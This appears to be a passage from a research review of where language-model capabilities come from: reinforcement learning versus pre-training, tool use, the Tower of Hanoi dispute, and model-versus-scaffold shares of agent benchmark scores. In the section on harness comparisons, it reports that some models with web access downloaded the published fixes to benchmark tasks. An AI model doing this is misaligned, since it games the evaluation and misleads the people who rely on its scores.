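*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* proposes that training has extended a model's abilities if the trained model can solve problems that the base model could not solve with the same large number of attempts. If only pass@1 improves, training has redistributed probability among solutions the model could already produce. The results above suggest that researchers should also give the base model enough tokens to finish, check that apparent new successes are repeatable, and find out whether similar solutions were in the pre-training text.

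Zhang, Lu and colleagues acknowledge that no finite number of failed attempts can prove that a model could not produce a solution. *On the Limits of RLVR* proves that this training mostly preserves the base model's support, the set of answers it could ever produce. This restricts little in practice, because a language model normally gives every possible text at least a tiny probability. A useful claim therefore needs to state a number of attempts, such as "not once in 1,024". The experiments of Yue, Yang, Zhang and Abdulsalam also stop at 32 billion parameters, so they do not show what the largest developers' much bigger models gain.

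### Agent skills before post-training

Agents need several skills, and these can appear at different times. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a 30-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench Verified at successive stages of pre-training. Base models do not reliably follow instructions, so they presented each task as a log to continue. They supplied the first three steps from another model's run and gave a short hint if the tested model repeated itself or submitted without changing anything.

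Stage 1 was general pre-training. In stage 2, the developers lowered the learning rate and trained the model on higher-quality text that included questions, answers and instructions. The share of tool calls that were valid rose from 79.8% to 97.1%, but the model still fixed the bug in only 10.2% of runs.

The large improvement in repairs came in stage 3:

| Stage | Text the model could read at once in training | Records of agents at work | Bugs fixed |
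|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8,000 tokens | No | 10.2% |
| 3 | 32,000 tokens | Yes | 27.3% |
| 4 | 128,000 tokens | Yes | 30.0% |
| 5 | 256,000 tokens | Yes | 30.7% |

During stage 3, the share of runs that produced a usable code change rose from 36.3% to 63.9%. The model also edited files and ran tests on its own more often.

Either the records of agents at work or the longer context could explain this. The records show how to edit and test, but work on a bug also produces a long log, which a model trained only on short contexts may handle badly. Still longer contexts in stages 4 and 5 brought only small gains, but that does not rule out context length as the cause, because 32,000 tokens may already have been enough for most bugs. To separate the causes, the developers would have to train one copy on the records with a short context and another on long text without the records.

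Post-training then made the skills more reliable. Qwen3.5-35B went from fixing 34.2% of bugs to 49.4%, and MiMo-V2.5 from 37.7% to 74.0%. Qin and colleagues call this comparison descriptive only, because the base and post-trained models ran in different scaffolds. With eight attempts per bug, the Qwen base model fixed 56.2%, which is above the post-trained model's 49.4%. The MiMo base model fixed 59.4%, still well below the post-trained model's 74.0%. Sharpening may therefore explain more of the gain for Qwen than for MiMo.

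### Compute and the best post-trained models

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, examined how pre-training compute limits what post-training can achieve. Using about 7,000 models, they estimated the score that 98% of post-trained models at a given level of compute do not exceed. They call this the capability boundary and fit it with an S-shaped curve:

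boundary = y₀ + L × S(a + b × log₁₀ C)

Here C is pre-training compute, S is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and the other letters are constants for each test. At 10²⁴ operations, the boundary is 83% on an instruction-following test, 56% on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and 54% on difficult mathematics.

Base models already score close to the boundary on knowledge tests such as MMLU-Pro, but far below it on mathematics and instruction following. Their scores also sometimes fall as compute increases, while the best post-trained scores rise much more consistently. Someone who compared only base models could therefore underestimate how much extra compute helps.

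The boundary stayed fairly stable over time on four of six tests, but it kept rising in mathematics. Better post-training, more mathematics in pre-training or more practice on similar questions could explain the rise. In experiments where every model was fine-tuned before testing, such practice accounted for most of the newer models' lead. The compute figure also excludes post-training and any teacher model. The boundary helps predict what developers can achieve with a given amount of compute, but it cannot show which part of their work raised the score.

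### Which early skills predict later performance

In *MobileLLM-R2*, Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2026) at Meta looked for signs in pre-training that a model would respond well to post-training. They gave the same post-training to checkpoints from the training of a small model and measured how well each one used tools afterwards. They fitted an equation that predicts this result from what the checkpoint could do before post-training, using its scores on 20 tests and its "sampling lift", which is how much more often it solves a problem in 16 attempts than in one (pass@16 minus pass@1).

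The equation was fitted to early checkpoints and tracked the results of later ones. Programming tests carried the most weight, 37.7% of the total, but Zhao, Chang and colleagues warn that the weights are "predictive associations, not causal effects". Many skills improve together during a single run, so their separate contributions are hard to estimate. With a checkpoint every 50,000 steps and a cut-off at 500,000, one run also supplies only about nine data points for 21 inputs. To show that programming skill itself helps, the researchers would have to vary the amount of code in pre-training and keep everything else the same.

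Sampling lift and the gains from post-training both shrank late in pre-training. Zhao, Chang and colleagues consider this consistent with the finding by Yue and colleagues that reinforcement learning mostly draws on solutions the base model can already reach. The support is indirect because Zhao, Chang and colleagues used fine-tuning and distillation for post-training, not reinforcement learning.

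A separate comparison at Meta varied the post-training data. A model trained only on long mathematical and programming solutions fixed none of the SWE-bench bugs, while one also trained on agent records fixed 27.0%. Both scored about 91% on a mathematics test. The first model may have failed partly because it was unfamiliar with the format, since Qin and colleagues' base models fixed some bugs after seeing three example steps.

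### Data, compute or a cause of its own?

Supervised fine-tuning and distillation fit reasonably well in the training data category, because their effect depends mainly on what the examples contain, as Meta's comparison shows. The effect of distillation also depends on how capable the teacher model was.

Abdulsalam and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with a method that trains a model on its own successful attempts as ordinary text. The model trained only on successes improved faster at first but then levelled off, because it also learned the invalid steps that some successful attempts contained. Reinforcement learning compared successes with failures, which suppressed many of those steps, and the model kept improving. Both methods used the same problems and the same checker, so the set of problems cannot explain the difference.

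Counting reinforcement learning only as compute would also hide the feedback it gives the model. It does use compute, both to write the attempts and to learn from them, which the pre-training formula C ≈ 6ND leaves out. But the model also gets information from a checker about which of its own answers were correct, and it would not get this from spending the same number of operations on reading more text.

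Reinforcement learning is therefore best treated as a separate cause, but its effect depends strongly on pre-training. In the invented language, the shortcuts appeared reliably only if the pre-training text contained replacements in long chains. Text with the same overall share of replacements but fewer chains did not reliably produce them. *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects* (Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni, 2026) reaches a compatible result for a simplified mathematical model, in which balanced pre-training data create hidden abilities that later training activates.

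"Post-training" is too broad a label to treat as a single cause. Qin and colleagues' model was trained on instructions and agent records before post-training began, but another developer might add the same material during post-training. Researchers comparing models need to state what text each model was trained on, what checked its answers and how many attempts it made, whatever the training stage.

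## What can a model do with tools that it cannot do without them?

A developer can also extend what a finished model does without changing its parameters, by connecting it to tools. Tools supply three different things:

- Exact computation: a Python interpreter multiplies two 50-digit numbers without error, while a model working in text can get any digit wrong.
- Information the model never learned: a search engine can return this morning's news, or facts that the developer deliberately filtered out of the training text.
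- Feedback from an environment: a model that runs its program and sees an error message can fix a fault it would otherwise have left in.

The same tool often supplies more than one of these. A Python interpreter does arithmetic, but its error messages are also feedback.

### Why a tool enlarges what a model can produce

Lin and Xu prove in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) that a tool can make new solutions reachable for a model. A model has some chance of producing almost any text, so they count a text as reachable only if its probability is at least a chosen threshold, ε. If ε is one in a million, a solution that the model would produce about once in a billion attempts does not count.

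The proof has three steps:

1. A model with a tool can choose never to use it, so it can still write anything that the same model could write without the tool.
2. Suppose a problem requires the output of a random oracle, an imaginary function that assigns a random string of m bits to each input and always returns the same string for the same input. A model with access to the oracle gets the string in one call. A model without access can only guess, and each guess is right with probability 2⁻ᵐ.
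3. For a complete solution y that contains the string, it follows that P(y without the tool) = P(y with the tool) × 2⁻ᵐ.

If m is 256 and the model writes y half the time with the tool, it writes y with a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁷⁸ without the tool. Any sensible threshold lies between these two probabilities, so y is in reach only with the tool.

Step 1 has a small gap because it shows only that the model with the tool could write the same texts, not that it would write them often enough to stay above the threshold. A model that has learned to call Python for everything may almost never write a solution in plain text.

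The choice of a random oracle matters more, because nobody can work out its output by reasoning. The tool in this proof therefore supplies new information. With an ordinary program, a model could in principle work out the output by tracing the code line by line. Lin and Xu cover that case with a separate argument about the number of tokens.

### The cost of doing it in text

A strategy is feasible within a budget of B tokens if the model can carry it out using no more than B tokens. The count includes the prompt, the model's own text and everything sent to or returned by the tool.

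Suppose a problem requires checking every number from 1 to 10 million. A program can do this with a loop of a few dozen tokens, which stays the same length however many numbers there are. A model working in text has to write out each check. At ten tokens per check, it would need 100 million tokens, and it would reach the 16,384-token limit that Lin and Xu set in their experiments after about 1,600 numbers. Even with a large enough limit, a model that made only one mistake per million checks would finish without a mistake about once in 22,000 attempts.

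Lin and Xu extend the argument informally to search engines and to external memory, such as a file. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) gives an example with recurrent models, which compress everything they have read into a fixed-size memory. Given a command that finds every occurrence of a pattern in the input, these models solved problems on graphs of 1,000 nodes, larger than the graphs they were trained on.

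The token argument compares two ways of carrying out the same algorithm, so it does not rule out a different, shorter algorithm. Adding up the numbers from 1 to 10 million takes 10 million steps in a loop, but the formula N(N + 1)/2 gives the sum in one line. A model without tools can still solve a problem if it finds such a shortcut.

### Mathematics with and without Python

To test the theory, Lin and Xu used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B to solve mathematics problems with Python. They compared it with a text-only model on two years of the AIME competition and on 512 of the hardest problems from a collection called Omni-MATH:

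| Test | Text only, 1 attempt | With Python, 1 attempt | Text only, 256 attempts | With Python, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 78.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.8% | 68.4% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| Omni-MATH | 35.9% | 51.3% | 68.4% | 82.0% |

In the experiments of Yue and colleagues, a model trained by reinforcement learning lost its advantage after many attempts, but here the model with Python kept its advantage. The AIME gaps at 256 attempts amount to only two or three problems, but on Omni-MATH, 15.4% of the problems were solved only by the model with Python and 1.8% only by the text-only model.

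The comparison changes both tool access and training, because the text-only model in the table is the original Qwen3-8B, without the extra training on 10,000 problems. If Yue and colleagues are right, that training would have done little for the score at 256 attempts, so Python probably explains most of the lead there. Python may explain much less of the lead at one attempt.

Python also seems to help with problems that are not mainly calculation. Lin and Xu had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rate how well a standard algorithm would solve each Omni-MATH problem. On the problems least suited to an algorithm, the model with Python still led the model without it by about 9 points at 256 attempts. In one case, it turned a geometry question about polygons into an equation and used Python to test all 10,000 possible pairs of side counts. In another, it checked a guess on numerical examples before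 attempting a proof.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks, the shortest solution has 2ᴺ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models from early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. The models had to write out every move and could not run code. On Tower of Hanoi, their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Accuracy collapsed at about the same size even when the prompt contained the complete algorithm, so finding a plan was not the models' only difficulty.

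Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, blame the test's set-up. At about eight tokens per move, the 8,191 moves for 13 disks would exceed the models' limit of 64,000 tokens. They also point out that a model with 99.99% accuracy per move would get every move right only 44% of the time.

Neither objection explains a collapse at eight disks. The solution takes 255 moves, or roughly 2,000 tokens, and a model with 99.99% accuracy per move would complete it 97% of the time. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50. That implies about 98% accuracy per move and less than a 1% chance of finishing. Accumulating errors can therefore account for the collapse, but only at a far higher error rate than the critics assumed. The error rate also varied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made more than 100 correct moves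 with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve.

Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, then let models use code. They tested DeepSeek-V3, Qwen 3 and the reasoning version of each, with five attempts at each puzzle size. With 9, 11 and 13 disks, all four models failed every time when they wrote out the moves, but succeeded every time when they wrote a program and Python ran it. When they wrote a program and then traced it themselves in text, they again failed every time. The prompts differed somewhat, but the contrast strongly suggests that the models knew the method but could not execute it reliably. They had very probably learned the method from their training data, since Tower of Hanoi is a common exercise for beginners in programming.

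Models could not solve every puzzle by writing code. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers have to swap sides, and no model solved it when there were three or more of each colour, even with Python. With three of each, the board has at most 140 arrangements, few enough for a simple program to search them all. Either the models wrote faulty programs or the grading did not recognise their output.

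In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another pair's agent unless their own agent is present. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini failed with five pairs and sometimes answered that the puzzle was impossible. With Python, it solved a version with 20 pairs. Its first plan was wrong, but its simulation exposed the error and it switched to another method. GPT-4o, which does not reason at length, solved versions with up to five pairs using Python, but with 20 it ran a flawed plan and did not detect the error. These results come from a handful of recorded sessions, so they do not establish a success rate. Song and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-R1 with Python solved most River Crossing puzzles with 7 to 13 pairs. Those successes are doubtful because Shojaee and colleagues dropped puzzles with more than five pairs after finding that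 they require a bigger boat.

Shojaee and colleagues had barred code on purpose because, they argue, programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data. Running one would therefore reveal little about reasoning, just as using software reveals little about whether a student can integrate by hand. Their experiment tests the model alone. Anyone who wants to know what a system can do in use needs the critics' results, which come from a model with an interpreter.

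### Scores across model generations

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions, according to a page of the same name. The tools included web search and code execution, but the model could also work for up to 3 million tokens while its software periodically condensed the earlier part. Some of the 7.9-point gain may therefore come from working longer rather than from the tools. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam and had another model check for answers copied from the web.

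Setting that gain beside other models' results is risky. *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* notes that published comparisons often mix scores on the full exam with scores on its text-only questions. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) offers a better comparison of two generations. It uses logic puzzles, and models either answer directly or check their work repeatedly and correct it:

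| Model | Direct answer | With repeated checking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, extended thinking | 6.0% | 6.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking | 27.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no extended thinking | 0.3% | 30.0% |

The two columns cover different numbers of puzzles. On the 84 puzzles that Opus 4.6 attempted both ways with extended thinking, checking raised its score by 4.8 points. Without extended thinking, checking raised the number it solved from zero to nine of 30 shared puzzles. Long reasoning and feedback partly substitute for each other on these puzzles, although repeated checking also lets the model use more computation on each one.

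Opus 4.6 benefited more from checking its work than Opus 4.5 did. Without extended thinking, it did better than Opus 4.5 only when the models could check their work, not when they answered directly.

### When tools do not help

Some models do worse when they answer in code than in text. In Blocks World, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, DeepSeek-V3 solved three-block puzzles in four of five attempts when it wrote out the moves, but in only one of five when it used Python. Its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, succeeded in every attempt with Python, even when the puzzle had 13 blocks.

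A model can also fail to use a tool it has. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes three ways in which extended thinking causes this:

- The model works out a calculation in its head, gets it wrong and never runs the code.
- It forms a strong guess and searches for confirmation, where a neutral query would have found the answer.
- It decides that a document is unavailable without trying to open it.

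*The Danger of Overthinking* (2025) found that reasoning models from early 2025 relied more on their own predictions about an environment than on the feedback it returned.

Using tools more often does not necessarily help. When Lin and Xu changed the training to encourage earlier use of Python, average calls per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3, but accuracy on AIME 2025 stayed the same. The benefit can depend on model size. In *Replacing thinking with tool usage enables reasoning in small language models* (2025), Llama models with up to 3 billion parameters repaired programs better after training to work through a tool than after training to reason in text. At 8 billion parameters, training to reason in text worked better.

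### Scaffolds that strong models build for weak ones

A weak model may use tools poorly because nobody has organised the task for it. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked whether a stronger model could organise the task instead. A "builder" model received 195 questions with answers and wrote a scaffold for a "target" model, whose parameters stayed fixed. The scaffold could contain prompts, rules, checks and ordinary code. The researchers then tested the scaffold on 3,900 questions about what characters in a story know, believe or want.

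| Builder of the scaffold | Average score of GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|
| No scaffold | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini itself | 68.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, low reasoning effort | 71.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, highest reasoning effort | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% |

All 57 scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini raised its score, to 76.3% on average and 91.2% at best. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 61.9% without a scaffold. GPT-5.4-mini gained 17 to 22 points, depending on the coding environment, when it built its own scaffold, and 27 to 31 points on average when other models built the scaffold. Those averages understate what strong builders add because they include Grok-0.1, which raised the score by only 7.5 points.

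But the best systems made little use of the target model, GPT-5.4-mini. In three runs that scored above 90%, code and fixed rules answered 86% to 99% of the questions without consulting it. These scores mostly measure how well the builder turned the test into a program. One of the four tests was especially easy to reduce to rules, because its wording often reveals whether a character saw something change. Other scaffolds relied more on the model, including one by Claude Sonnet 4.6 that scored 87.0% although code answered only 46% of the questions.

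Scaffolds added fewer percentage points to the stronger model's score. With scaffolds from the same five builders, GPT-5.4-mini rose from 48.8% to 75.0%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 76.1% to 87.1%. The gains are closer as shares of errors removed, at 51% and 46%. Almost all of Gemini's improvement came from the test that could be solved with rules. The scaffold lowered Gemini's score in 9 of 20 combinations of builder and test, mainly on tests where Gemini had already done well alone.

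This kind of transfer resembles distillation, except that the stronger model's skill ends up in software instead of the weaker model's parameters. The gain still depends on whatever scale, data and post-training made the stronger model capable. Through this transfer, the release of a stronger model can improve systems built on an older one without any further training of the older model.

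## How much of an agent's performance belongs to the model and how much to the software around it?

A leaderboard for coding agents gives each combination of model and scaffold a single score, which doesn't separate their contributions. Exam designers have a similar problem, because a student's mark depends on both the student's ability and the difficulty of the questions. They use item response models to estimate both together from which students answered which questions correctly. Bulut applied an item response model to agents, with programming tasks as the questions, and split each agent's ability into a part for the AI model and a part for the scaffold.

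### An item response model for agents

The equation predicts log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

log-odds of success = model ability + scaffold ability + pair effect − task difficulty

Log-odds of −1, 0 and 1 correspond to a 27%, 50% and 73% chance of success. Suppose a model's ability is 1.0, its scaffold's ability is 0.5, the pair effect is −0.2 and the task's difficulty is 0.3. The log-odds are then 1.0 + 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 1.0, or a 73% chance. In a scaffold with an ability of −0.5 and no pair effect, the same model would have log-odds of 1.0 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 on that task, or a 55% chance.

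The pair effect is how much better or worse a model and scaffold perform together than their separate abilities predict. It includes any real interaction between the two, chance differences between runs, and anything the leaderboard's labels omit, such as a newer scaffold version or more attempts.

Bulut fitted the equation to the 166 runs on SWE-bench Verified, which give 83,000 results on single tasks. The fit estimates how much each kind of ability varies, measured by its variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The equation treats the three parts as independent, so their variances add up and each part has a share of the total:

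model share = model variance / (model variance + scaffold variance + pair variance)

The estimated variances were 1.66 for models, 1.19 for scaffolds and 0.29 for model-scaffold pairs, or 53%, 38% and 9% of their total.

### Why the first split is unreliable

Because 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold, the data cannot separate model ability from scaffold ability for most runs. If an agent combines a model and a scaffold that appear nowhere else on the leaderboard, and its total ability is 1.0 above average, its own results provide no evidence of how to divide that 1.0. The fitting procedure therefore divides it in proportion to the variances estimated overall, assigning about 0.53 to the model, 0.38 to the scaffold and 0.09 to the pair.

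Bulut therefore repeated the analysis on a connected core of the leaderboard, found by repeatedly removing runs whose model appeared in only one scaffold or whose scaffold appeared with only one model, until none remained. This left 35 runs, with 10 models and 10 scaffolds. In this core, the model accounts for 81% of the variance, the scaffold for 14% and the specific pairing of the two for 5%.

With so few runs, the intervals are wide: 54% to 93% for the model, 2% to 39% for the scaffold and 2% to 14% for the pair. A statistical test could not rule out that scaffold ability makes no difference in the core (p = 0.11).

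The scaffold share fell from 38% to 14% mostly because the estimated variance of the models tripled, from 1.66 to 5.11. The estimated variance of the scaffolds fell only from 1.19 to 0.85. If the model variance had stayed at 1.66, the scaffold share in the core would have been 30%.

The scaffold's 14% share still matters in practice. Its variance of 0.85 is a standard deviation of 0.92 in log-odds. On a task that an average agent solves half the time, a scaffold one standard deviation above average would raise the chance of success to about 72%, compared with about 91% for a model one standard deviation above average.

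Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 computer-terminal tasks, provides better data. More than half of its 55 models appear in several scaffolds, and most of the 143 runs include five attempts at each task. The model's share is 88%, the scaffold's is 8%, and the remaining 4% belongs to the specific pairing of the two. The interval for the scaffold's share is only 4% to 14%.

The benchmark's developers ran many of the models in one reference scaffold, Terminus 2. Bulut estimated the ability of 25 models without using those runs, and the estimates correlated at 0.95 with the models' ability in Terminus 2. A model that does well in other scaffolds therefore usually does well in Terminus 2 too.

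Knowing the scaffold did little to improve predictions of an agent's score. For new combinations of model and scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, the full equation, which includes the scaffold, was off by 7.4 points on average, while the mean of the same model's other runs was off by 7.2. On Terminal-Bench, the average errors were 4.1 points for the equation and 4.9 for the mean.

Bulut points out that none of these shares is a causal estimate, because teams choose their models and scaffolds together. If the most skilled teams build the best scaffolds and also pick the best models, the leaderboard cannot fully separate the model's effect from the scaffold's.

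### What counts as the total

Other researchers have reported scaffold shares as low as 0.3%. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, ran three open models in each of three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. They divided all the variation in whether single attempts succeeded:

- Differences between tasks accounted for 31.7%.
- The model accounted for 2.65%, the scaffold for 0.29% and the pair for 0.36%.
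- The remaining 65% was variation between attempts that none of these factors explained.

Bulut's total excludes task difficulty and the chance involved in a single attempt. Removing both from SWE-Bench Pro V2 leaves only 3.3% of the variation, of which the model accounts for 80%, the scaffold for 9% and the pairing of the two for 11%. These shares are close to Bulut's for the connected core. The 0.3% and the 14% do not conflict, because they are shares of different totals.

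*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) ran five open models in five scaffolds, the software around the model, on 107 medical tasks, three times each. Averaged over four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance in performance, the scaffold for 12%, particular combinations of model and scaffold for 12%, and differences between repeated runs for 18%.

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, tested three models in four scaffolds on τ-bench, where agents handle customer-service requests. They attribute 2.9% of all variation to the scaffold and 0.8% to the model. The table leaves out tasks, repeated runs and unexplained variation, and divides only what remains:

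| Test | Models | Scaffolds | Model share | Scaffold share | Pair share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all runs | 111 | 65 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, connected core | 10 | 10 | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 55 | 45 | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 3 | 3 | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| Medical tasks | 5 | 5 | 71% | 15% | 15% |
| τ-bench | 3 | 4 | 19% | 70% | 11% |

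The model has the largest share in every row except τ-bench. The rows are only roughly comparable, because Bulut measures ability in log-odds while the others use scores, and the pair share includes some chance variation.

### How the choice of models, scaffolds and tasks changes the shares

The τ-bench result depends heavily on one scaffold. These are the average scores on 15 tasks:

| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
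|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Few-shot | 0.733 | 0.533 | 0.600 |
| Act | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| ReAct | 0.533 | 0.467 | 0.400 |

ReAct, in which the model alternates between written reasoning and actions, was the worst scaffold for all three models. GPT-4o scored 0.267 lower with ReAct than with tool-calling, a difference of four tasks. Without the ReAct results, the share of variation explained by the model rises from 19% to 56%, and the share explained by the scaffold falls from 70% to 21%. The three models were also fairly close in ability, with averages between 0.57 and 0.67, which limited how much variation the choice of model could explain. Bulut's SWE-bench runs vary much more, from under 1% of tasks solved to 79%.

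Scores also vary by chance from run to run. When Zhang and colleagues ran Sonnet with tool-calling a second time, its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867. That increase is half the size of the largest difference between scaffolds, and they do not treat any of the differences as statistically established.

Whether the model or the scaffold matters more can also depend on which models are compared. When Wang and colleagues included all five models, changing the scaffold produced 0.64 times as much variance as changing the model on the medical tasks that required finding facts in long patient histories. With only the three models in their main comparison, it produced 1.45 times as much.

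The scaffold matters more for some tasks than others because tasks make different demands on it. The scaffold and its interaction with the model explained 40% of the variance in performance at finding facts in long histories, compared with about a quarter on average across all the medical tasks. Very easy tests leave little room for scaffolds to differ. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95.6% of tasks in every scaffold. But Inkling, the weakest of the three models, solved 91.6% in OpenCode and 84.1% in Pi, where it failed nearly twice as often.

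### Ranges on the SWE-bench leaderboard

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) audits much the same leaderboard as Bulut's analysis but seems to give scaffolds far more importance. It measures ranges, the gap between the best and worst score, instead of variances. Scores for the same model in different scaffolds typically spanned 15.6 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for the same scaffold with different models.

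Part of the contrast with Bulut comes from squaring, which makes the smaller factor look less important in a variance than in a range. In Bulut's core, the standard deviation across scaffolds is about 41% of that across models, but the variance is only 17% as large.

A typical range within one scaffold also covers only the few models that a team submitted. Liu and colleagues corrected for this by fitting a model effect and a scaffold effect to 20 overlapping model-scaffold combinations. The model effects then ranged over 47.9 points and the scaffold effects over 37.6. Models had the larger effect, as in Bulut's analysis, but by a much smaller margin. The two analyses fit different sets of runs, and each set has so few combinations that a single unusual one can change the result considerably.

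Ranges also grow with the number of systems and include changes unrelated to the choice of scaffold. The widest range, 29.8 points, is for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which appears in nine scaffolds. Three of its submissions used EPAM's scaffold at different dates and solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks, a difference of 23 points with the same model and nominally the same scaffold.

Liu and colleagues also tested nine interactions and found six statistically significant. This is compatible with Bulut's finding that pairs account for a small share of the variation, because with 500 tasks per run, a test can detect an interaction with near certainty even if the interaction contributes little to the overall variation.

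### Comparing a change of scaffold with a second run

Few of these comparisons show how much a score would have changed if the researchers had run the same agent again. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, used such reruns as their baseline. They ran seven models in three widely used scaffolds (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode) on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with no internet access. In earlier runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the published fix in 71% of their attempts, so Liu and Han discarded those runs.

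On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in a typical comparison, the same share as rerunning the same scaffold. No scaffold was consistently best. On 445 easier tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points on average across four models.

Some combinations of model and scaffold did differ by more than chance would explain. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds on the larger set. Many of the model's responses reached the length limit, and OpenCode did not let it continue them. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent. A developer who tested OpenCode with only one of these models would have misjudged how well it worked with the other.

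A small test can easily miss such effects or show ones that aren't real. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks detects a real difference of a dozen points only about half the time, while a comparison on 445 tasks detects a difference of about 5 points four times in five.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* estimates how well a benchmark's ranking would hold up under new conditions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Across nine benchmarks, rankings of complete agents (a model plus its scaffold, the software around it) scored 0.94 to 0.99, while rankings of the underlying models scored 0.15 to 0.84. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the scores for model rankings by at most 0.10, because most of the uncertainty comes from testing so few scaffolds.

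### A 28-point gap on GAIA

GAIA tests agents on general assistant tasks such as browsing the web and reading files. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds (the software around the model), with three attempts per question. On the harder of two difficulty levels, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in a ReAct scaffold and 84% in one that divides the work among a planner, an actor and a reviewer.

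This was the largest of ten gaps, one for each model at each level. The smallest was 3 points, also for Opus, on the easier level. These figures exclude attempts that a fault in Anthropic's service interrupted. If those attempts count as failures, the 28-point gap shrinks to 14 points.

The scaffolds also differed in their tools. The ReAct scaffold had a web browser but no search tool or text editor, while the other two had search and an editor. One of those two used the planner, actor and reviewer, and the other wrote a complete plan before acting. Opus gained almost the same amount over ReAct from each (1.20 and 1.29 in log-odds, pooled over both levels). Most of the gap is therefore between scaffolds with different tools, and the study cannot separate the effect of the tools from that of how each scaffold organised the work.

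Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. This held for the Anthropic models on the easier level, where the gap between scaffolds was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. It did not hold on the harder level, where the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. A strong model may have little to gain from a better scaffold on easy questions but more to gain on hard ones.

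### Cost gives a different answer

All these comparisons count solved tasks. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, also counted tokens when they ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 terminal tasks. Changing the scaffold moved the success rate by 0 to 8 points, and changing the model moved it by 4 to 10. But tokens used per solved task differed about 40-fold between scaffolds, from roughly 28,000 with Goose to 1.1 million with OpenCode for one of the models. Switching models changed this number by a factor of 1.3 at most.

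Vats and Golev acknowledge that part of the 40-fold gap may come from differences in how the scaffolds count tokens. Liu and Han priced each run from its own token counts and found smaller differences, from under 10% to a factor of 3 or 4 depending on the model. Even a factor of 3 matters on a fixed budget, because a cheaper scaffold allows more attempts.

### What a share of variance leaves out

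A share of variance describes differences among the systems that researchers tested. It gives no information about a component that all of them have. Suppose a weaker and a stronger model each run in three scaffolds, and only two of the scaffolds include a terminal, the tool for running commands:

| | Scaffold A (terminal) | Scaffold B (terminal) | Scaffold C (no terminal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 40% | 44% | 0% |
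| Stronger model | 60% | 64% | 0% |

A researcher who compares A with B will attribute 96% of the variance to the model and 4% to the scaffold. A researcher who compares A with C will attribute about 4% to the model and 93% to the scaffold. Both studies use the same models and the same terminal. The terminal accounts for none of the variance because every system has one, but neither model can solve a single task without it.

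Liu and Han compared mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is a terminal, with Claude Code, which adds special tools for searching and editing files. Their scores differed by 0.2 points, which suggests that the extra tools add little once a model has a terminal. The comparison does not show how the models would do without a terminal.

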